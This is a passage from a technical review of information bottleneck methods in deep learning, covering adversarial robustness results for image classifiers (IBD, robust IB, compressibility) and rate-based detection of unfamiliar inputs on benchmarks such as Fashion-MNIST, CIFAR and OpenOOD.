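One such method, Information Bottleneck Distillation (IBD), comes from Huafeng Kuang and colleagues in 2023. In distillation, a small "student" network learns to imitate a larger "teacher". The IBD teacher has already gone through adversarial training. The student trains on adversarial pictures too, and its loss has three parts:

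1. the cross-entropy on unaltered pictures,
2. the cross-entropy on adversarial pictures,
3. a penalty for the squared difference between the student's internal features and the teacher's on adversarial pictures.

Kuang and colleagues use the third part in place of the information bottleneck's compression term. This part has little in common with the penalties in VIB and CEB, because it doesn't bound the number of bits the student retains about a picture. The penalty would be zero for a student that perfectly copied a very detailed teacher. Good results from IBD are therefore only weak evidence that retaining less information makes a network robust.

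Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation*, added a second teacher to IBD, trained only on unaltered pictures, to recover some of the ordinary accuracy that adversarial training costs. They compared their method with earlier ones using AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks that includes the two AutoPGD attacks from the re-test. Their CIFAR-10 results, in per cent, include two other bottleneck methods, InfoAT and HBaR, and a distillation method without a bottleneck, RSLAD:

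| Training method | Unaltered pictures | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 83.4 | 51.5 | 47.8 |
| TRADES, a variant of adversarial training | 83.5 | 53.3 | 49.8 |
| HBaR | 85.1 | 52.8 | 49.8 |
| InfoAT | 84.0 | 53.2 | 49.8 |
| RSLAD | 83.4 | 54.7 | 51.5 |
| IBD | 83.6 | 54.7 | 51.8 |
| IBD with two teachers | 84.0 | 54.8 | 51.9 |

Each of these methods scores only about three or four points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD. The CEB and ordinary networks in the re-test lost far more under stronger attacks, so the small gap is a good sign that misleading gradients didn't inflate these methods' PGD scores.

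In the table, plain adversarial training reaches 47.8%, about three times the 15.8% of the best CEB network in the re-test. The two results are fairly comparable because both groups used a form of ResNet-18 and a budget of 8, although their sets of attacks were not identical. The CEB network was more accurate on unaltered pictures, at over 90% compared with 83.4%.

InfoAT and HBaR score two points more than plain adversarial training, but they only match TRADES, which has no bottleneck. IBD scores four points more than plain adversarial training, but RSLAD, which distills a robust teacher without a bottleneck term, scores only 0.3 points less than IBD. The second teacher adds another 0.1 points. The experimenters don't report how much these scores vary between training runs, and differences this small could easily be due to chance.

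Takahashi and colleagues' other experiments support the same conclusion. IBD uses adjustable "attention" weights to determine which of the teacher's layers each student layer should imitate. In one of their two training set-ups, these weights all became equal, and removing them raised IBD's AutoAttack score from 51.8% to 51.9%. Making the student larger had a much greater effect, raising the score from 44.3% with one million parameters to 53.5% with 21 million.

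Takahashi and colleagues recount that distillation first seemed to protect networks against gradient-based attacks, until Carlini and Wagner designed stronger attacks that broke it. Later work found that the robustness comes from adversarial training, and that distillation is an efficient way to pass it on to a smaller network. A fair test of the bottleneck would take one of these combined methods, change only the amount of information that the student's representation retains, and measure that amount alongside the AutoAttack score. The comparison between IBD and RSLAD doesn't do this, since the two methods differ in other ways and neither measures the information retained.

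## Why retaining less does not guarantee lower sensitivity

Fischer's hypothesis assumes that a representation is harder for an attacker to disturb when it retains fewer bits about an image. The weak results under strong attacks might mean only that VIB and CEB are poor ways to remove information, or that this assumption is wrong. We can test the assumption without training a network, and it does not hold in general.

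### Two codes with the same number of bits

Suppose the label is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input consists of a large feature equal to 10 times the label and a small feature equal to 0.1 times the label. The only possible inputs are then (10, 0.1) and (−10, −0.1). A code that records the sign of either feature contains exactly 1 bit of information about the input and 1 bit about the label. The input also contains 1 bit about the label, so both codes are at the MNI point.

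Suppose an attacker can change each number by up to 0.2. The large feature falls from 10 to 9.8 at worst and keeps its sign, since flipping it would take a change of more than 10. The small feature can go from 0.1 to −0.1, which flips the code and the predicted label.

Mutual information is the same for both codes because it depends only on how often each input occurs together with each code, not on the distance between inputs. Dividing the large feature by 100 would make it as fragile as the small one without changing any mutual information. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2019), in *Extracting robust and accurate features via a robust information bottleneck*, call the standard bottleneck "blind" to such rescaling.

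A code that retains irrelevant information can be more robust than one that retains less. If the input also has a third number, a "colour" that is 10 or −10 regardless of the label, then a code for the signs of the large feature and the colour retains 2 bits. The colour bit is useless for predicting the label, but a change of 0.2 can't alter either bit. The code for the sign of the small feature retains only 1 bit, which the same change can flip.

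An encoder that uses the large feature can still be sensitive to small changes. For example, it could output +1 only when the feature exceeds 9.9. This code still has 1 bit, but lowering the feature from 10 to 9.8 flips it. Because 9.8 never occurs in the data, the encoder's output at that value doesn't affect the mutual information. Korshunova and colleagues make the same point about real networks. Bottleneck losses don't penalise mistakes on altered inputs, so these losses don't determine where a network's decision boundaries lie.

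### A trained bottleneck on two toy problems

These codes show what the MNI criterion permits, but training might still tend to find the sturdy ones. Korshunova and colleagues tested this on a slightly harder problem. Their sturdy feature x₁ is spread evenly between 0 and 10 when the label is +1, and between −10 and 0 when it is −1. The fragile feature x₂ lies between −1 and 1, and its sign matches the label 90% of the time.

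The sign of x₁ gives the full bit about the label. The sign of x₂ gives only about 0.53 bits, and it adds nothing once the sign of x₁ is known. The ideal bottleneck code therefore records the sign of x₁ and ignores x₂.

They trained a VIB classifier with a two-coordinate code for 1,000 steps. The classifier did not rely on x₁ alone, and shifting x₂ by 1 against the label was enough to make it misclassify examples. A shortage of data is unlikely to explain this result, because each training step used 1,024 new examples. They tested the classifier on examples from the unlikely region where x₂ has the wrong sign, but left x₁ consistent with the label, so a classifier that used only x₁ would have been just as accurate there.

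Korshunova and colleagues don't know why this happened. They suggest the cause could be the training algorithm, the approximations in the VIB loss, the conflict between its two terms, or something else. The noise in the code may also have contributed. When x₁ is close to zero, a smooth encoder produces a code that the noise can easily push to the wrong side, and x₂ then helps identify the label.

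VIB did better on another toy problem, taken from earlier work by Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues. One feature equals the label 95% of the time. Another 100 features are very noisy, each with a mean of 0.3 times the label and a variance of 1. Each noisy feature is of little use alone, but their sum has the right sign 99.9% of the time. An attacker who shifts each of them by 0.6 reverses what they indicate.

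Here the VIB classifier did seem to concentrate on the single reliable feature, and it was more robust than an ordinary linear classifier, but only when it kept its noise at test time, which Fischer and Alemi's CEB networks do not. It was also less accurate on ordinary inputs. The single feature carries about 0.71 bits of information about the label, while the 100 noisy features together carry at least 0.98. A network that ignores the noisy features therefore compresses past the MNI point and discards information about the label, as expected if fragile features can be useful.

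### Lipschitz constants and smooth encoders

A measure of sensitivity has to include distance. The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest number K for which

distance between f(x) and f(x′) ≤ K × distance between x and x′

holds for every pair of inputs. If a classifier predicts the label from the sign of a score f(x), an attacker needs a change of at least |f(x)|/K to flip it.

Adding noise to the code doesn't remove the problem. For example, two encoders could both add Gaussian noise of variance 1, as CEB does, with one dividing the large feature by 10 and the other multiplying the small feature by 10. Both produce a mean code of +1 or −1, so their codes have the same distribution for each label. They therefore have the same mutual information, cross-entropy, VIB rate (0.5 nats with a standard Gaussian) and CEB penalty (zero). But their Lipschitz constants are 0.1 and 10, so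 flipping the sign of the mean code takes an input change of 10 for the first encoder and 0.1 for the second.

In practice, training might still favour the large feature because the network can use it with smaller weights. The bottleneck loss is equal for the two encoders, so that preference would come from the training algorithm or from a separate penalty on large weights.

The same issue arises in variational autoencoders (VAEs), which compress a picture into a noisy code and reconstruct the picture from that code, with a penalty like the VIB rate. *Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack* (2019) argues that the noise encourages similar pictures to have similar codes, which makes the encoder smoother. But because attacks still succeed, the paper concludes that the standard set-up doesn't smooth the encoder enough.

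Putting more weight on the compression penalty may not fix this. Korshunova and colleagues report that one group found such VAEs more robust, while another disputed this using different measures. A third group, Taylan Cemgil and colleagues, attributed the lack of robustness to the training objective, which can't control the encoder on inputs outside the data. On this view, something else has to force the encoder to be smooth.

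Cemgil and colleagues' smooth encoder does this directly. As *Autoencoding Variational Autoencoder* (2020) describes the method, it finds the small change to each training input that moves the code most, then trains the encoder to keep the two codes close. *Task-Agnostic Robust Representation Learning* (2022) gives compression and smoothness separate penalties:

β · KL(p(z|x)‖r(z)) + λ · [ the maximum over permitted changes of KL(p(z|x)‖p(z|x_adv)) ]

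The β term limits how much the code retains, and the λ term limits how far an attacker can move it. The paper keeps β small because strong compression might make the code less expressive, so its robustness must come mainly from λ. Finding the worst change requires an attack such as PGD at each step, so the method closely resembles adversarial training. *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (2025) also uses adversarial changes to smooth the codes, in this case for image generation.

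### Adding Fisher information to the bottleneck

Pensia and colleagues measure sensitivity without running an attack. Their measure is the Fisher information of the code with respect to the input:

Φ(Z|X) = average over x and z of ‖∇ₓ log p(z|x)‖²

Φ is large when a slight change to the input greatly changes the probabilities of the codes. For a linear encoder with one output and noise of variance 1, Φ is the squared weight. The encoder that divides the large feature by 10 has Φ = 0.01, and the one that multiplies the small feature by 10 has Φ = 100.

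If an attacker changes an input by a small L2 distance ε, the KL divergence between the new and old code distributions is at most about ½ε²Φ, with Φ evaluated at that input. For a change of 0.2 to the relevant feature, this gives 0.0002 nats for the sturdy encoder and 2 nats for the fragile one. The robust information bottleneck adds Φ to the usual objective:

minimise −I(Z;Y) + β I(X;Z) + λ Φ(Z|X)

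Pensia and colleagues prove that a classifier that sees only the code can't be more sensitive, by this measure, than the code itself. They also derive a guarantee for a classifier that takes a majority vote over many noisy codes. Its margin on an input is the share of votes for the winning class minus the share for the runner-up. Leaving out smaller terms, for any η above zero,

share of inputs that no change up to ε can flip ≥ (share with a margin above √η) − ε²Φ/η

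Suppose 95% of inputs have a margin above 0.5, so that η = 0.25, and the attacker's budget is 0.1. If Φ = 1, at least 91% of inputs are safe. If Φ = 100, the lower bound is negative, so it gives no guarantee.

They also prove a result closer to Fischer's hypothesis, but in the opposite direction. For continuous inputs with a smooth distribution, an upper limit on Φ also limits I(X;Z), so a code that is hard to disturb can't hold unlimited information. The hypothesis requires the converse, that a code with little information is hard to disturb. The two encoders above contradict this, because they retain the same amount of information but their Fisher information differs by a factor of 10,000.

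Pensia and colleagues first tried the penalty on artificial data with two classes, centred at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), each with variance 2 in the first coordinate and 0.2 in the second. The best linear classifier for unaltered points gives the second coordinate ten times as much weight as the first, which makes the classifier easy to attack. A stronger penalty shifted weight towards the first coordinate. As the penalty increased, accuracy under an L2 attack of size 1.1 rose at first and then fell as noise obscured the code, while accuracy on unaltered points fell throughout.

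Under FGSM attacks on MNIST with a budget of 0.1, a small one-layer network without the penalty had 14.3% accuracy, and a small deeper network had 2.6%. The penalty made both more robust, though only up to a point for the deeper network, and reduced their accuracy on ordinary images. PGD attacks lowered accuracy further but showed the same trend. Stronger attacks reportedly still defeated the classifier, so the penalty was not a complete defence.

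One weakness of Φ is that it measures sensitivity only very close to each training input. Suppose an encoder computes tanh(100 × small feature), which is very close to +1 or −1 except in a narrow zone around zero. At 0.1 the curve is almost flat and Φ is less than a trillionth, but a change of 0.2 can still flip the code. The Lipschitz constant is 100, which reflects the steep part. A penalty on Φ could therefore produce a network that is flat around its training inputs and fragile a short distance away. Such flat areas can also cause gradient obfuscation.

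### The argument from low information to low sensitivity

Zhu, An and Niu (2020), in *Guess First to Enable Better Compression and Adversarial Robustness*, argue for the direction that the hypothesis needs. They adapt an inequality from neuroscience:

I(X;Z) ≥ ½ · average of log Φ(x) + c

where Φ(x) is the Fisher information at input x, and c doesn't depend on the encoder. If it holds, reducing I(X;Z) must eventually reduce Φ, at least on a logarithmic average, and a low Φ makes the code stable. They present this as an "intuitive explanation" and not as a full theory.

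The derivation starts from the problem of estimating the input from the code. An unbiased estimate, one that is right on average, can't have a variance below 1/Φ(x). Zhu and colleagues assume that some estimate reaches this limit. A high Φ then means that the input can be estimated precisely from the code, which requires many bits. They also assume that the estimates have nearly the same entropy as the real inputs.

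Strongly compressed codes are unlikely to satisfy these assumptions. For example, a code that holds little more than a photograph's category cannot give an unbiased estimate of the whole photograph. In the two-feature example, the encoder that multiplies the small feature by 10 allows an unbiased estimate with the minimum variance, but the noise blurs that estimate by 0.1. Because the true values are exactly 0.1 and −0.1, the estimates are much more spread out than the inputs. The entropy assumption therefore fails, which is how this encoder can combine a high Φ with at most 1 bit.

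A low average for the logarithm of Φ also gives weak protection. If nine inputs in ten have Φ = 0.01 and the tenth has Φ = 100,000,000, the logarithmic average corresponds to a Φ of only 0.1, but an attacker could easily disturb a tenth of the inputs.

Wei and Stocker (2016) had already questioned the underlying inequality in *Mutual information, Fisher information, and Efficient coding*. They found that Fisher information is better understood as an approximation to mutual information than as a lower bound on it. When noise is small, it gives an upper bound, which again means that low sensitivity limits information, not that limiting information ensures low sensitivity.

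The experiments by Zhu and colleagues don't settle whether retaining less lowers sensitivity, because they penalise information about the true label in the internal representation, not information about the picture. They can do this because their network receives a guessed label along with the picture and scores how well the two match.

Under transfer attacks using PGD with a budget of 0.15 on MNIST, an ordinary network scored 53.7%, while one version of the new design scored 84.1% without the penalty and 87.2% with it. On Fashion-MNIST, the corresponding scores were 12.4%, 48.6% and 48.0%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the new design and its training loss.

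### Compressible weights and sensitive directions

A network can also be simple in that its weights are easy to compress. Engineers compress networks to save memory and computation, either by removing weak neurons (pruning) or by replacing a large weight matrix with a low-rank approximation that needs fewer numbers. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues, 2025) finds that weights that are easy to compress in these ways can make a network easier to attack.

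A weight matrix W stretches its input in perpendicular directions by different factors, called its singular values. The largest, written ‖W‖₂, is the layer's Lipschitz constant for L2 changes. The Frobenius norm ‖W‖_F, the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, measures the overall size of the weights. A matrix is easy to approximate at low rank if a few singular values are much larger than the rest.

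Two layers can both have a Frobenius norm of 10, one with singular values of 5, 5, 5 and 5 and the other with 10, 0, 0 and 0. The second layer is far more compressible, but it can amplify an attacker's change tenfold if the change is in the right direction, while the first can amplify it at most fivefold.

Barsbey and colleagues' spectral bound expresses this for any layer:

‖W‖₂ ≤ [ (1 − r) / (1 − s) ] · (√h / k) · ‖W‖_F

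Here h is the layer width, k is the number of dominant singular values, and r is the share of the sum of all singular values that lies outside those k. The spread s is 0 if the dominant values are all equal and approaches 1 if the smallest of them is tiny compared with the largest. For a fixed overall weight size, the limit rises when fewer singular values dominate or when the dominant ones are more unequal.

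The paper also proves a lower limit, because an upper limit can rise without the true value rising. When r is zero, ‖W‖₂ is at least ‖W‖_F/√k, so the lower limits for the two example layers are exactly 5 and 10. A similar upper limit covers L∞ attacks on layers in which a few neurons have most of the weight.

The limit for a whole network is the product of the limits for its layers, corrected for alignment because one layer may amplify a direction that the next ignores. In a two-class problem, the average loss under attack exceeds the ordinary loss by at most the product of the attack budget, this limit and the size of the final classifier's weights. On MNIST, with digits 0 to 4 as one class and 5 to 9 as the other, this bound was about ten times too high but ranked the networks well, with a correlation of 0.947 between the bound and the measured increase in loss.

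They then fine-tuned two pretrained image classifiers with a penalty that concentrates the weights in fewer neurons. One was a Vision Transformer (ViT) on CIFAR-10, and the other was a Swin Transformer, a related design, on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. The attack was AutoPGD with an L∞ budget of 2 on the 0 to 255 scale, a quarter of the usual size. Accuracy is in per cent:

| Penalty strength | ViT, unaltered | ViT, attacked | Swin, unaltered | Swin, attacked |
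|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.0 | 38.3 | 88.9 | 38.4 |
| 0.001 | 92.6 | 36.2 | 87.7 | 36.0 |
| 0.005 | 92.1 | 36.9 | 88.7 | 35.7 |
| 0.01 | 89.3 | 21.9 | 88.0 | 32.6 |
| 0.05 | 87.3 | 12.3 | 88.1 | 15.5 |
| 0.1 | 82.9 | 11.1 | 87.5 | 8.3 |

The Swin results are especially clear because accuracy on unaltered pictures hardly changed while accuracy under attack fell by more than three quarters. Testing only on unaltered pictures would not have revealed this drop.

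Other experiments support the proposed mechanism. In a small network with weights of fixed overall size, attacks on the compressible version lined up with a few dominant singular directions, while attacks on the ordinary version used many. Compressible networks were also more vulnerable to universal perturbations, which are single changes that fool a network on many pictures. Making all the weights larger increased vulnerability to ordinary attacks but not to universal perturbations. The harm persisted under adversarial training and carried over when Barsbey and colleagues froze a compressible encoder and reused it for a new task.

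The effect of compression on robustness depends on the kind and degree of compression. Very light penalties sometimes made a network slightly more robust. Setting individual weights to zero, wherever they are in the matrix, could offset the harm from concentrating weight in a few neurons. Reducing the inequality among the dominant neurons also helped pruned networks keep more of their robustness.

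How compressible a layer's weights are does not determine how much information its output retains about the input. A rank-1 layer reduces an image to one number, so its weights are very compressible, but without noise that number can hold unlimited information about a continuous input. Conversely, a layer could rotate a 784-pixel input and shrink it to a hundredth of its size in every direction. This layer's singular values are all equal, so it has no good low-rank approximation. Yet if the pixels are independent Gaussians with variance 1 and the output has noise of the same variance, the output retains less than 0.06 bits about the input.

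Barsbey and colleagues did not train VIB or CEB networks or measure I(X;Z), so their results don't show that bottlenecks make networks fragile, but they do suggest a way this could happen. The class means of a ten-class CEB network span at most nine dimensions, and the penalty pulls each picture's code towards its class mean. An encoder might achieve this by strongly amplifying a few directions in the picture and suppressing the rest, and no term in the loss directly discourages the amplification. Comparing the singular values of CEB networks trained at different ρ would show whether this happens.

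## Detecting unfamiliar inputs

An ordinary classifier's label probabilities don't directly measure whether a picture resembles the training data, so it can label an airplane "dog" with high probability. A network trained with VIB also gives each picture a rate, which is high when the picture's code falls where there are few training codes, even if the label's probability is high.

### The rate as a second signal

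In the earlier example of two classes with codes centred on −3 and 3, a typical picture has a rate of about 0.69 nats when the shared distribution has a peak at each centre. Suppose an unfamiliar picture gets a code at 9. This code is even further from the first class, so the odds in favour of the second class rise from e¹⁸ to e⁵⁴. The label looks more certain than it does for a typical picture, but the rate has risen to 0.69 + ½ × 6² = 18.7 nats.

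Alemi, Fischer and Dillon tried this on Fashion-MNIST in *Uncertainty in the Variational Information Bottleneck* (2018) and found pictures on which the two signals disagree. Some garments were typical clothes with a low rate, but their category was unclear, and the network split its prediction about equally between two categories. The network labelled one handbag "handbag" with very high confidence, but the picture had a high rate, apparently because the handle was unusually long. Label probabilities alone can't separate these two kinds of uncertainty.

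But a high rate doesn't always mean that a picture is foreign. Alemi and colleagues gave a similar network the 10,000 test pictures mixed with 10,000 upside-down copies, and looked at the ten pictures with the highest rates. Only five were upside down. Of the other five, two each showed two pairs of trousers, two showed unusual coats, and one showed a sandal that the network had labelled as a sneaker. Someone who only wants to reject things that aren't clothes would count the five upright pictures as false alarms.

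### The first tests on Fashion-MNIST

Alemi and colleagues compared a VIB network with an ordinary one, each of which labelled about 93% of the test clothes correctly. They tried two scores, the rate and the entropy of the label probabilities. They also tried temperature scaling on the ordinary network, which here means dividing its class scores by 100 before the softmax. Each cell gives FPR@95 (the share of unfamiliar inputs that pass when 95% of familiar ones do) and then AUROC (where higher is better), in per cent:

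| Unfamiliar inputs | Ordinary, entropy | Ordinary with temperature scaling, entropy | VIB, entropy | VIB, rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 79.5 / 87.3 | 0.6 / 99.2 | 43.8 / 90.8 | 9.6 / 97.6 |
| MNIST digits | 78.4 / 73.2 | 41.9 / 88.9 | 63.3 / 83.2 | 27.3 / 92.7 |
| Mirrored clothes | 86.7 / 66.0 | 77.1 / 67.8 | 81.1 / 65.7 | 73.0 / 68.7 |
| Upside-down clothes | 64.5 / 85.6 | 38.5 / 92.1 | 45.0 / 86.4 | 34.4 / 89.7 |

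The rate outperformed the unscaled ordinary network on all four collections, but temperature scaling removed most of that advantage. Compared with the scaled network, the rate was clearly better on digits, slightly better on mirrored clothes and worse on noise. On upside-down clothes, the scaled network had a better (higher) AUROC but a worse (higher) FPR@95.

The poor scores on mirrored clothes are understandable, because a mirrored T-shirt still looks like an ordinary T-shirt. The rate rose mainly for sandals, sneakers and ankle boots, which nearly always point left in Fashion-MNIST.

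Entropy was better than the rate at detecting the network's own mistakes, with an AUROC of 91.2% against 84.7%. This fits the idea that the two scores measure different things. Temperature scaling lowered the ordinary network's AUROC on this task from 91.3% to 74.7%. But a user can compute the entropy both with and without scaling, so an ordinary network can also provide one signal for mistakes and another for unfamiliar inputs. The rate is a more principled signal, but these results aren't a strong reason to retrain a network to get it.

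### Weak compression did best

In 2020 Fischer ran a similar test with an ordinary network, a weakly compressed VIB network (ρ = 4), and strongly compressed VIB and CEB networks (ρ = 0). CEB has no code distribution shared by all inputs, so he fitted one separately, without letting it affect the training. He also added adversarial pictures from the Carlini–Wagner attack. Each cell again gives FPR@95 and AUROC in per cent:

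| Unfamiliar inputs | Ordinary, entropy | VIB at ρ = 4, rate | VIB at ρ = 0, rate | CEB at ρ = 0, rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 35.8 / 93.5 | 0.0 / 100.0 | 80.6 / 57.1 | 0.0 / 100.0 |
| MNIST digits | 59.0 / 88.4 | 0.0 / 100.0 | 12.3 / 66.7 | 0.1 / 94.4 |
| Upside-down clothes | 66.8 / 88.6 | 0.0 / 100.0 | 17.3 / 52.7 | 0.0 / 90.7 |
| Carlini–Wagner pictures | 15.4 / 90.7 | 0.0 / 100.0 | 0.0 / 98.7 | 0.0 / 99.7 |

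The weakly compressed VIB network had perfect scores throughout, while the strongly compressed one let through 80.6% of the noise, far more than the ordinary network. Fischer concluded that retaining more information than the minimum "may not be harmful" for detection, but that retaining less is harmful. This doesn't fit a simple reading of his hypothesis, under which weaker compression should make detection worse.

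The total amount of information doesn't explain the results either, since the VIB and CEB networks at ρ = 0 retained about the same amount. But the VIB network was less accurate, which suggests that its codes held less information about the label and more irrelevant information.

Some of the figures in this table can't be right. If no unfamiliar inputs pass at the 95% threshold, then at least 95% of the familiar inputs look more familiar than every unfamiliar one, so the AUROC must be at least 95%. More generally,

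AUROC ≥ 0.95 × (1 − FPR@95)

The CEB network's AUROC of 90.7% on upside-down clothes breaks this rule, and its 94.4% on digits is just below the required 94.9%. The VIB network at ρ = 0 should have an AUROC of at least 83% on digits and 79% on upside-down clothes, but the table lists 66.7% and 52.7%. The journal version repeats these pairs from the preprint.

The mistake is probably in the AUROC values. Fischer also reports the area under the precision–recall curve, another measure of how well a score separates the two groups. This area is 100.0% for CEB on upside-down clothes and above 91% in both of the doubtful VIB cases. These values are consistent with the low false positive rates.

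Judged by FPR@95 alone, the strongly compressed VIB network was better than the ordinary one on everything except noise. It still did worse than the other two bottleneck networks on noise, digits and upside-down clothes, so there is still evidence that retaining too little is harmful, but it is weaker than the AUROC column suggests. The ordinary network also had no temperature scaling, which had been the strongest competing method in 2018.

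The rate flagged the adversarial pictures almost perfectly in all three bottleneck networks, but Fischer ran the attack at its default settings, which optimize only for a changed label. The rate has a gradient, as the loss does, so an attacker who knows about the detector could search for a change that produces a wrong label and keeps the rate low. Carlini and Wagner had already bypassed ten other detection methods, so high scores against an attacker who ignores the detector are not very reassuring.

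### How compression could hide unfamiliar inputs

There is also a theoretical reason to expect compression to harm detection. Suppose every training picture is an X-ray. Features that identify a picture as an X-ray would help to reject a holiday photograph, but not to tell one disease from another. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) prove in *Domain Feature Collapse* that if these features are independent of the ones that determine the class, the smallest code that still predicts the label contains no information about them. An unfamiliar picture with the right class features could then get a normal code and a normal rate.

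The theorem doesn't show that this must happen, because it concerns mutual information on the training data, where every picture is of the same type. This doesn't determine how an encoder responds to other types. An encoder can ignore such features among X-rays and still give a photograph a very strange code. Fischer's CEB network at ρ = 0 seems to be an example. It was close to the minimum on Fashion-MNIST, which Yang and colleagues count among their single-domain datasets, but it flagged nearly all noise and digit images as unfamiliar.

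Yang and colleagues used standard training rather than VIB or CEB. They trained one network to classify pictures of colon tissue and tested it on eight foreign collections, including digits and chest X-rays. With confidence as the score, 53.0% of the foreign pictures passed as familiar on average, and 38.2% of the digits did. Only 12.5% passed when they scored the same network by the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a picture's features lie from those of the known classes. Yang and colleagues attribute the high pass rate under the confidence score to lost information, but much of the information was evidently still in the representation and the confidence score did not use it.

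They got even better results by adding a second network, DINOv2, trained on a wide variety of images. Comparing a picture's DINOv2 features with those of the training pictures rejected nearly all foreign pictures. However, it missed 67.4% of pictures from tissue classes they had left out of training, whereas the Mahalanobis score missed 40.8%. A two-stage detector, which used DINOv2 to reject foreign pictures and the colon network to look for new tissue classes, missed 0.2% of the foreign pictures and 41.5% of those from new classes. So detecting a new class of a familiar type of picture may require different features from detecting a foreign picture.

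Zhao and Cao (2022), in *Dual Representation Learning for Out-of-distribution Detection*, make a related argument about features only weakly linked to the label. A network that recognises dogs by their heads may ignore their bodies, and then confidently label any object with a similar head as a dog. They trained a second network to use the evidence the first had neglected and averaged the two predictions. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, the average AUROC over eight unfamiliar datasets rose from 78.7% to 81.9%. For a 100-class subset of ImageNet, it rose from 75.2% to 76.9%. The gains are modest, and Zhao and Cao don't measure how much information either network retains, but the improvement is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts.

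### A codebook in place of one shared distribution

The rate can only be as good as the shared distribution behind it. If that distribution fits the training codes badly, a high rate may say little about whether an input is unfamiliar. Apostolopoulou, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024), in *A Rate-Distortion View of Uncertainty Quantification*, address this with the Distance Aware Bottleneck (DAB). It replaces the shared distribution with a codebook, a small set of code distributions q₁, q₂, … that together summarise the training set. Training repeats four steps:

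1. Update the encoder and classifier to predict the labels while keeping the codes close to the codebook.
2. Assign each training picture to the codebook entries, with the most weight on the nearest.
3. Move each entry towards the codes of the pictures assigned to it.
4. Update the record of how often the pictures use each entry.

The detection score for a new picture x is its average distance from the entries:

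score(x) = Σ wₖ(x) · KL(p(z|x)‖qₖ(z))

where wₖ(x) is the picture's weight on entry k. With a single entry, the score is the ordinary VIB rate.

They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on two unfamiliar collections. SVHN contains house numbers, and CIFAR-100 contains small photographs of other classes, which are harder to tell apart from CIFAR-10. AUROC is in per cent, averaged over ten training runs:

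| Method | SVHN | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 95.6 | 89.2 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 97.0 | 91.6 |
| VIB | 71.5 | 66.3 |
| DAB | 98.6 | 92.2 |

Plain VIB did much worse than an ordinary network, even though VIB's shared distribution was a mixture of ten Gaussians, matching the ten entries in DAB's codebook. Apostolopoulou and colleagues found that VIB's ten components mixed up pictures of different classes, while each DAB entry came to represent mostly one class. A version of DAB with a single entry scored 90.6% and 74.6%, so the rate depends heavily on how one fits the distribution. VIB's success on Fashion-MNIST evidently doesn't carry over automatically to harder pictures.

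DAB's advantage also comes from the distance score, not from more cautious predictions. Scoring inputs by the entropy of the same DAB network's predictions gave an AUROC of 96.4% on SVHN and 89.1% on CIFAR-100, about the same as for the ordinary network.

A middle range of compression worked best. On CIFAR-100, the AUROC was 70.0% at β = 0.0001, 92.2% at β = 0.001 and 91.4% at β = 0.01. Weak compression did the most harm here, which supports the hypothesis more than Fischer's result does. But the explanation Apostolopoulou and colleagues give is specific to the method. If β is too low, nothing keeps the training codes near the codebook, so distance from it no longer shows whether an input is unfamiliar. If β is too high, the codes cluster so tightly that new pictures of familiar classes fall outside the clusters. Limiting the code to two coordinates instead of eight also lowered the AUROC,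 to 67.8%.

DAB has had one test at a larger scale. A version trained on ImageNet reached an AUROC of 74.3% on ImageNet-O, a collection of 2,000 unfamiliar pictures, while an ensemble of ordinary networks reached 64.2%. The test compared DAB only with the ensemble, which labelled familiar pictures more accurately (78.4% compared with DAB's 76.1%).

In 2025, the Jensen–Shannon bottleneck of Dorent and colleagues reached an AUROC of 100.0%, compared with 94.6% for VIB, but only at distinguishing MNIST digits from random noise, which is an easy task. Seven years earlier, an ordinary network with temperature scaling had reached 99.2% against noise on Fashion-MNIST, but it did much worse against digits and altered images of clothes.

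### Large benchmarks

Researchers now compare detectors on OpenOOD, a benchmark that uses CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and two versions of ImageNet as familiar data. It separates "near" collections, which look similar to the familiar pictures, from "far" ones. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Mondal, Xie and colleagues, 2025) compares more than twenty detectors on it. The paper's own method came first on the full ImageNet, with an average AUROC of 89.0%, followed by a detector called ASH with 88.7%. Plain confidence came seventeenth with 81.6%. Most of the progress has been on far collections, where the new method scored 96.2% and confidence 85.2%, compared with 78.2% and 76.0% on near collections.

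The winning method, from Mondal and colleagues, also uses the information bottleneck. It leaves the trained classifier as it is and looks for a compressed version of its features that retains information about whether an input is familiar. Y is now "familiar or unfamiliar" instead of the clothing category, so the compressed features must keep whatever marks a picture as unfamiliar, which VIB's code can drop. The drawback is that this approach needs assumptions about the unfamiliar inputs, or examples of them. Mondal and colleagues pass each feature through a simple function with seven adjustable settings, which they tune on a sample of unfamiliar pictures.

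The detectors in this comparison all work on ordinarily trained classifiers, which excludes the VIB rate, and there seems to be no published result for the rate on OpenOOD. The closest evidence comes from Apostolopoulou and colleagues, who tested CIFAR-10 networks on CIFAR-100, where VIB scored 66.3%. OpenOOD's near test for CIFAR-10 averages results on CIFAR-100 and a second collection. Plain confidence scores 88.0% on that test, and the method of Mondal and colleagues scores 89.5%. DAB's 92.2% is higher than both, but it came from a larger network and from CIFAR-100 alone. A direct comparison would have to run DAB and the rate on the same networks and collections as the leading detectors.

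## Staying accurate when the data change

A system should flag unfamiliar things, but it should also keep labelling familiar ones, such as a coat, correctly under new conditions like heavy rain. Bottleneck training has produced small but consistent gains in accuracy on corrupted photographs. It has done less well when the change breaks a pattern that predicted the label during training, and some researchers argue that a network should retain more information in such cases.

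### Corrupted and naturally hard pictures

Besides attacking their 86 ImageNet networks, Fischer and Alemi tested them on two collections of difficult photographs. ImageNet-C corrupts the ordinary test photographs in 15 ways, including pixel noise, blur, snow and JPEG compression, each at five strengths. ImageNet-A contains 7,500 unaltered photographs from 200 of the classes. These photographs expose common weaknesses of ImageNet networks, such as relying on a texture that often accompanies a certain label.

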